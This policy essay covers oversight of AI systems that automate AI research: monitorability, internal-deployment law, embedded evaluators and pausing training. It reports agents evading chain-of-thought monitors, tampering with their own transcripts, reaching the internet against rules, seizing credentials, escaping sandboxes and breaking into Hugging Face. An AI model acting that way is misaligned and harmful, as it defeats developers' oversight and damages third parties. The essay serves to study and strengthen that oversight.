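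A company can also lower the stakes of the approval by starting at a smaller scale. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller runs cannot reveal behavior that appears only at full scale, but they give the people signing the safety case some results to review.

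### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes "I'll fake this result" before doing so, but it can only examine the model's actions if the chain of thought doesn't mention the faking. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

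AI systems' reasoning has been getting harder to monitor. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. GPT-6.2 Astra was later even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests.

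If a monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many attempts get through. A safety case that relied on the old figure would no longer be valid, even if nobody had changed the monitor.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urge frontier developers not to do anything that further reduces monitorability while they still depend on it for safety. Korbak had worked at OpenAI on finding the cause of its decline in Astra-class models. OpenAI dismissed all three, accusing them of sharing sensitive information without following the proper procedures, an accusation they dispute. There is little disagreement with their advice on monitorability, though their dismissal might make them harsher critics. Mediafax reports that, in an internal note, an OpenAI research manager fully agreed with their recommendations.

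Developers can at least avoid teaching models to hide their reasoning. If an automated grader reads the reasoning and penalizes a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators have other evidence if the reasoning is uninformative.

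The problem is harder when a less readable model is also more capable or cheaper to run, because a company that gives it up could fall behind a competitor that keeps it. OpenAI has proposed making monitorability the first safety check that developers share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the proposal does not yet set a passing mark. Until it does, a company could set its own minimum catch rate on staged attempts and stop any run that falls below it.

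### Using a successor inside the company

Once staff start using a successor, it can begin working on the next model. Internal use therefore deserves its own approval, even if the training run went well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as applying only to a given context. A case for training a model in a sealed environment does little to show that giving it access to the company's codebase is safe.

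The rules for internal deployment are less settled than those for training. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal deployment. In November, the company said a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external use. It also said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves it unclear when the group must do so. OpenAI's governance framework, which addresses Californian and European rules, covers models in internal use only "in some cases."

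OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows why a trial period is valuable. The company gave a limited group access to the model, saw unwanted behavior that its tests had missed, and paused internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows an entire session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

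Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

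The replay could test the safeguards only against familiar failures, and those did not always recur. OpenAI later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. This is encouraging, but the report's reliability depends on the company's ability to detect evasion.

The user's power to resume a paused session is also a weak point. Users know best what they asked for, but they want the work finished and may not understand a risk to other parts of the company. Letting them decide after minor alerts keeps work moving. If the model has tried to get around a restriction, someone outside the project should decide.

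A company could therefore first approve a model for internal use by a small group, until a fixed date, and exclude work on the code that trains, grades and monitors the next model. Staff would widen access only after reviewing what happened. Access would end automatically if nobody renewed the approval, so the company could not expand the model's role by failing to make a decision.

### Whether automation leaves room for oversight

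In *The Argument* in September 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper raised the more basic objection that automating AI research reduces human oversight by design. If she is right, better review procedures would work against the purpose of the automation they are meant to govern.

Some researchers describe removing people as the goal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training setup for a small language model, then let an agent work on it overnight, and it found improvements he had missed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes his conclusion that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck." He limits this advice to work with an objective measure of success, but much AI research has one.

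Lermen, in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that automated research produces too much information too quickly for people to oversee. He considers chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile remedy that may not work for future systems.

The more AI speeds up research, the more a company gains by cutting the remaining human work, most of which is oversight. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 10 on direction and review. If AI made the other 90 hours instant, the project would take 10 hours, a tenfold speed-up. Any further gain would have to come from cutting those 10 hours.

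Developers generally say that people's work will change, not disappear. If AI systems become able to build their successors, Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort to oversight and verification, and to work with AI on tools for checking results. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases but let it proceed with more confidence. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have also backed a statement, published in full by Clark, that society may need the option to gain time to strengthen oversight. It also acknowledges that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

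The objection is right about what happens by default, but it does not prove that companies cannot keep oversight. They can decide to make the research wait for certain reviews, however long those take. This gives up part of the speed-up that automation was supposed to provide. A developer that promises both full speed and undiminished human oversight should have to explain how it will find enough hours for review.

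*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Clymer and others, proposes four minimum safeguards for companies that use AI to develop AI. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. They should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from automated research. Their security should be strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

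The requirement that people understand what they approve is the hardest to enforce, because a signature on an approval form doesn't show whether the signer understood it. Before a successor goes into internal use, a board could test the responsible person's understanding by asking them to explain, without help from an AI system, what changed in the successor's training, who or what graded it, and which result would have led them to reject it.

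## Giving governments and outside evaluators a view inside

A board can question the person who approved a successor for internal use, but people outside the company may not know that the successor exists. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In early 2026, METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That lag is fairly short at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, a developer would achieve in those two months what now takes 20.

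Public release also brings scrutiny without a regulator having to arrange it, because customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists investigate. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use brings none of this. The internal version of a model may also be riskier than the public one. Developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A government therefore learns little about the version that does the research by testing the public one.

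Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the main American and European rules. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use, assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist. The legal texts support much, but not all, of this criticism.

### What the rules require

| Law, code or bill | Requirements for internal use | Who receives the information | From when |
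|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers internal use, regular summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports, usually within 15 days | The public sees the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same framework and summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a disclosure statement | The public sees the framework; a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets the rest | January 1, 2027 |
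| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, a safety framework and incident reports, if the Act covers internal use | European regulators | August 2, 2025 |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and model weights on request | The Department of Energy | A bill that senators introduced in September 2025 |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The public report required at deployment therefore does not cover a model used only inside the company.

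Separate duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally."

The law does not define "extensively," as Kwon and Casper object, but the word appears only in the duty to review risks before a decision. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send the state summaries of risk assessments apply however little the company uses the model. The ambiguity matters most for small trials, because a company could reasonably argue that a trial as limited as OpenAI's first one with its long-running model is not extensive, and so skip the review that should come before it.

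In other respects the law is weaker than Kwon and Casper suggest. A developer can replace the quarterly schedule they describe for summaries of internal risk with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The power to pass reports to other agencies, which they describe as general, is given for incident reports and reports from employees, and the text doesn't mention the summaries. If a summary described a sharp acceleration in AI research, the office might need another legal basis to warn the governor.

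The public will not see the summaries either. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53's most important omission is the pace of research. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A developer whose research doubled in speed would have to report this only if its own assessment linked the speedup to such an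 incident.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan and colleagues. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Every other category requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't count unless someone is killed or injured.

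The law's revenue threshold could miss the kind of company that most needs watching. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would not have to send any summaries, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

The other threshold is computing power, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Suppose a model needs 2.5 × 10^26 operations today, and better software cuts the requirement to a third within a year. The same model would then need about 0.8 × 10^26 and fall outside the law. If software progress were ten times faster, that cut would take about five weeks. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions, but only once a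 year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), so its law has many of the same gaps.

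The main improvement is the disclosure statement. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without one, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The rule applies before any public release, so the state will at least know which companies to ask. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Kwon and Casper caution that the register will identify developers but won't show which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are.

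New York's new office can also make rules, and might use them to define "extensively," which California's law leaves to the companies. But New York's Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

California gives whistleblowers more protection than New York does. It requires large developers to give staff who handle critical safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and to update them every month on the investigation. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent in New York. That is a serious weakness, because an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a company's summary is wrong. California's protection doesn't cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill.

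### The European Union

The EU AI Act does not expressly cover internal deployment, so whether it applies depends on how regulators and courts read it. Pistillo argues that they can read it to include internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union." A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent seems to fit that definition.

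The Act treats AI models separately from the systems built around them, and its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. This could leave out models used only inside the company that built them. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, largely closes that gap, because under it a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that does research as an agent needs tools and access to computers, so it will nearly always be part of such a system.

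But under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion is better read as not covering research agents, at least when they write the code or grade the tests for a successor that the company plans to sell, though a developer might argue that it does. Pistillo still considers the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

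There is also an exemption for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads it narrowly. A model built to study how neural networks work might qualify, while one that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not. The boundary is unclear because a discovery from a purely scientific project could become the basis of the next commercial model.

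Whether the Act applies could depend just as much on where the system and its results are used. The Act may apply to an American developer if its staff in Europe use the internal system or results it produced elsewhere. A company that kept both out of Europe would have a much stronger argument that the Act did not yet apply.

The accompanying code of practice comes closest to requiring disclosure about successors. It treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must report how each model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they intend to use other AI systems to improve the model over the next six months.

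Kwon and Casper say that regulators will not receive these detailed reports for purely internal models, because the reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which most models in serious internal use already count as on the market. If that reading is right, regulators should get the reports; otherwise, they will mostly have to rely on general descriptions of company policy and on reports of serious incidents.

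In either case, the company largely decides when a model has changed enough to need another assessment. Suppose a developer improves an internal system by 1% every day. No single improvement looks important, but after 90 days the system is about 2.4 times as good. A rule that requires reassessment only when the latest change is material could miss the entire improvement. Regulators could avoid this by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they fully assessed.

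### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would give the Department of Energy access to code, training data and model weights. This is far more access than either state law provides. But the department could request this material only from developers it knew about, and the bill gives it no way to find a developer that releases nothing.

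The bill's enforcement has a similar gap. It would prohibit a developer from deploying a system that had not met the requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could break its duty to cooperate for years undetected, as long as it kept the system inside the company and no employee reported the violation.

### Proposals for a closer look

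Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to file standard reports on the automation of AI research, including agreed indicators of its extent and pace. Companies would also report how they decide to expand the internal use of research systems, who oversees those systems and what incidents occur. These reports would fix the main omission in SB 53 and let a regulator compare companies, which is almost impossible while each one chooses its own measures.

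Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would go beyond the state laws in several ways. It would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earn little or have no products. Developers would have to include automated research among the risks they assess, and report any theft of a model's weights even if no one was hurt.

Under this framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they sell. An independent evaluator would read the complete report, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. The evaluator would also say whether the company's redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything important.

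Anthropic proposes that readers of the public version of a report should judge the level of risk similarly to people who have seen everything. Its own August report might well have met this standard, because METR agreed with its low estimate of catastrophic risk, even though METR found that it understated the acceleration of research. The standard should therefore also cover the pace of research, since a government preparing for an intelligence explosion needs accurate information about both.

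A review every six months could also come long after a model has started work on its successor. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment. Deciding when internal deployment begins is difficult, since a model can move gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide when the rule starts to apply. A regulator could look at what the system does, such as whether the company depends on it or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well but relies on the company's own description. Alternatively, the rule could apply once the model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation. That is easier to verify but is a weaker measure of danger, because a harmless model that summarized documents would reach the limit just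 as quickly as one that redesigned training runs. OpenAI could reach a limit of one trillion tokens, for example, in about two and a half hours if it devoted all its chips to the model, or in ten days if it used 1% of them.

Evaluating models before every internal deployment would also become harder as research accelerated. Suppose an evaluation takes three weeks. A developer that produced a new internal model every three months would spend almost a quarter of that time waiting. If it produced one every three weeks, each model would be out of date by the time its evaluation ended. Evaluators would then have to work alongside the developers and assess the models as they changed.

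### What resident inspectors and bank examiners can do

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Chan and colleagues cite two American precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

The nuclear commission stations inspectors at power plants. Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space and let them move around the site as freely as regular employees. The inspectors report their findings to the commission, which can order the owner to fix a problem or suspend operations. Bank examiners may legally examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop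 an unsafe practice.

In both cases, the inspector is backed by an institution that can give orders. A private evaluator has only the access that the company grants and the ability to publish. Publishing can embarrass a company into changing course, but it would not help much if the company ended the arrangement when the findings became uncomfortable.

An evaluator with comparable access at an AI developer would need a current list of internal models, records of decisions to train and use them, and alerts from the systems that monitor them. The evaluator should also be able to speak to staff without a manager present. Otherwise, the company could present its best safety case without mentioning a training run that an employee had tried to stop.

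*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), argues for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Assessors should examine these practices as well as the models because a company can ignore its own alerts even when its model passes every test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators as part of his call to slow frontier AI development. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

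METR has used inside access to measure Anthropic's acceleration and, with Redwood Research, to find vulnerabilities at OpenAI. Outsiders with access only to public models could have done neither.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. METR could not overrule the company's redactions, and an 11-week examination provides no warning of what happens afterward. To judge whether the companies have kept their promises, an outsider would need to know who the embedded evaluators are, how long they will stay, what they may see and whether the company can remove them.

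On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could make outside audits normal among the largest American developers, but it gives auditors no legal right to see an internal model that a company wants to hide.

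### Objections to outside access

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. A description of how a developer trained its best model could be worth billions to a competitor, and a regulator might leak it or have to release it under a transparency law. Kwon and Casper reply that officials in banking, nuclear power and medicine already have ways to check confidential information. California has already exempted its summaries from public records requests. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details but leave them mostly free to publish their concerns, including about the company's conduct during the review.

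With these protections in place, the need for secrecy is a reason to limit publication, but it does not justify withholding the information from an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential.

Security is a harder problem, because an internal model may be the most valuable thing a developer owns and each additional person with access gives a thief another target. The danger is greatest when evaluators need a version without its usual safeguards. Anthropic would require evaluators to maintain security in proportion to the harm that misuse of their access could cause. Having them work on the company's premises and equipment would be safer still, because no copy would leave the building. Outside scrutiny may also improve security overall, since competition gives companies a reason to skimp on protections that slow them down.

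Evaluators who depend on developers for money or future access may hesitate to criticize them. A company could also look for the most lenient evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 50% chance of rejecting a company's risk assessment. If the company could try them one after another and publish only a favorable review, it would get one about 97% of the time. If a government agency assigned one evaluator at random, the company's chance of a favorable review would fall to 50%.

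Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high, along with publicly rating evaluators and paying them from a common fund. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had reviewed. These safeguards are sensible, and the common fund seems particularly important, because an evaluator whose income comes from one developer has a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on companies, though it would also make them more dependent on government.

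Governments may use oversight to serve their own interests. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow AI research at every company except one it favored. Officials with early access to a powerful internal system might also use it to weaken the institutions meant to restrain them. To reduce these risks, Anthropic proposes holding models with the same capabilities to the same standards, allowing the agency to act only on specific violations, and letting companies challenge its decisions quickly in court.

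Those limits would make abuse harder, but they could also delay a response to a danger that the law's drafters did not foresee. The law could reduce that risk by letting an agency examine any internal system that worried it, while still requiring the agency to persuade a judge before imposing most penalties. Sharing the findings with a legislative committee as well as the executive branch would make it harder for officials to hide a warning or invent one.

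## Slowing or stopping AI research

An inspector who finds a dangerous training run can do little unless someone has the power to stop it and is willing to do so. People can slow AI research at several points, from one agent's access to a whole data center. The times and costs in this table are rough judgments, except for the 30-minute limit, which OpenAI set for itself in August 2026.

| What to slow | Who can act | How quickly | Main cost |
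|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's permissions | Automatic monitors, engineers | Seconds to minutes | An unfinished task |
| An experiment or evaluation | On-call staff | Within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert at OpenAI | Late or lost results |
| A training run | Research and safety leaders, executives, the board | Hours to stop, days or weeks to restart | Idle chips and a later release |
| Internal use of a model | Executives, the board | Hours to days | Slower research across the company |
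| Work in a data center | The operator, for a developer or government | Minutes, if everyone has agreed on a procedure | Harmless work may stop too |
| Frontier development in one or more countries | Governments | Months or years | Delayed benefits and perhaps a lost lead |

The fastest ways to slow or stop AI research also have the narrowest effects. For example, withdrawing one agent's access would have achieved little in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which involved roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents.

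OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company now stops suspicious activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This could take an hour in total, during which 1,200 agents would do 1,200 hours of work, or 150 eight-hour days. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would remove much of the delay.

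If staff paused a training run for two hours once a week because they couldn't rule out an alert, the run would lose about 1% of its time. Monitoring takes up much more capacity. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which over a year equals ten weeks of that work. A company in a hurry would therefore save more time by cutting its monitoring than by refusing to pause, so a board should look at how much computing power goes to monitoring as closely as it looks at the company's ability to stop a run.

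*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules on who may stop a training run in a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. Any member of the technical staff could halt training by contacting a designated person, who would not interact with the model and so could not be influenced by it. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop it.

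An employee could abuse the power to pause a training run to sabotage the project. Requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour limits the damage, since an hour is a small loss in a run that may last three months.

A developer could lose the ability to stop its own systems and need data center operators to do it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. A stop command might fail if it passes through systems the agents control, but an operator can still cut the power. However, an operator who doesn't know what each chip is doing would also shut down harmless work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with operators and developers beforehand on ways to pause specific AI research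 workloads.

Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal authority. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order restricted who could use the models but did not restrict what research Anthropic could do with them.

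Officials also need to hear about a danger in time. In 1959, the United States set up a dedicated system for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year the time for a warning to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar system for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. In this project, the president could also order an immediate halt, going through the same designated person as the staff.

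### How OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorized message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw this |
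| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team opened an incident, but its leaders didn't know how significant the board was |
| By July 8 | OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI's post doesn't name who approved the restart |
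| July 10–13 | Agents used exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| July 16 | The break-in became public | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and then the public |

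The June alert came two weeks before OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, on July 11. OpenAI took 23 days from the alert to understand what its agents had done, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said it discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

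A stop button would not have been enough to prevent this, because the on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation on June 27 and decided against it. OpenAI's new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas before they seem to have needed a reason to stop. The staff in June had traced the alert to real agent activity, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm. The new rule would have required them to pause, provided the monitoring system had given the alert top priority.

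Restarting in July was a separate mistake, because the people in charge didn't yet understand why agents had been using the message board. The repairs happened to erase the board, but agents had built a new one by July 8. A company should have to explain what caused a problem before it restarts the work, because removing the visible damage may leave the cause in place.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor for this review using what it had learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident.

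Ending each attempt at a task after a fixed amount of work might have helped, and OpenAI would have lost little information about what its models could do. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Most of the activity also came from agents that spent unusually long reasoning about a task. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

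Outsiders know less about these decisions than about the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. Those dates include the attack but exclude the decision of June 27, the response to the outage and the discovery on July 19. For these events, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account, which describes no decision by its board of directors. State officials may learn more, since by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

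### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI began pausing some of its work immediately after the incident. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

| What OpenAI paused | Length | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
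| Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied, as OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately | Isolated the work more strictly |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Tested and strengthened its defenses and expanded monitoring |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Set new safety and security requirements |
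| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Attacked its own defenses, fixed the flaws and improved its shutdown systems |

The August measures did not stop all AI research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI says the cost and delay were great but gives no figures, so other companies can't use its experience to budget for a pause.

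The largest run stayed on hold for longer than the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company used the time to set stricter requirements for the run's training environment. Because smaller runs can continue, a company can announce a pause while much of its research goes on. A useful announcement would therefore include the share of research compute that has stopped.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its research systems during the pause. The agents escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It did not find an easy way for agents to reach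 the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The pause had some value, because OpenAI found flaws before training resumed. But OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart on October 23. Training had resumed 22 days earlier, so outsiders could not object before it restarted. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities they had found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

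OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra gave thezvi's post on OpenAI's safety-case guidelines its title.

If AI research accelerated, short pauses would become more valuable but harder to accept. At ten times today's pace, an 11-day pause would delay research that now takes almost four months. The pause would give employees more time relative to the pace of research, but a competitor that kept working would gain that much progress.

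### Slowing down alone or together

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and safety research can keep up. It wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic expects that it would also slow down or pause if a system for verifying this existed. This statement of intent is weaker than the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

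Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would let a rival take the lead and would fail to start the wider public discussion that Anthropic thinks is missing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

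Those estimates assume that the rival is only slightly behind. If an American developer with a six-month lead sped up to ten times today's pace for five weeks and then stopped, it would gain roughly another year of progress, and a rival that continued at today's pace would need about 18 months to catch up. A late pause could therefore last longer than an early one before the rival caught up, but the developer would have to let a dangerous acceleration begin first. The extra lead would disappear if the rival stole the model or accelerated too.

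A company can pause to fix its own systems, as OpenAI did in 2026, even if its competitors don't. But if it wants to give legislators time to respond to AI in general, its competitors need to stop too, because their models would create many of the same risks.

By autumn, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, but President Trump disagreed. His disagreement matters because companies that promise one another to slow down still can't negotiate a treaty or inspect a foreign government's data centers.

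Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understated the obstacles. He points out that its essay never mentions China, without which a global pause would be impossible. He thinks China has shown some interest in safeguards mainly to reduce the American lead. He may be right, but a government that joins an agreement for selfish reasons can still comply with it, as long as others can check.

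### What inspectors would have to find

Anthropic warns that whoever continues during a pause could take the lead, which gives every participant a reason to cheat. How much a cheater could gain depends on how quickly the others would notice. A cheater could gain six months of progress if inspectors took that long to discover a secret training run, but cheating would hardly be worth the risk if they needed only a week. If AI research moved ten times faster than it does today, however, even a week of cheating would yield more than two months of progress at today's pace.

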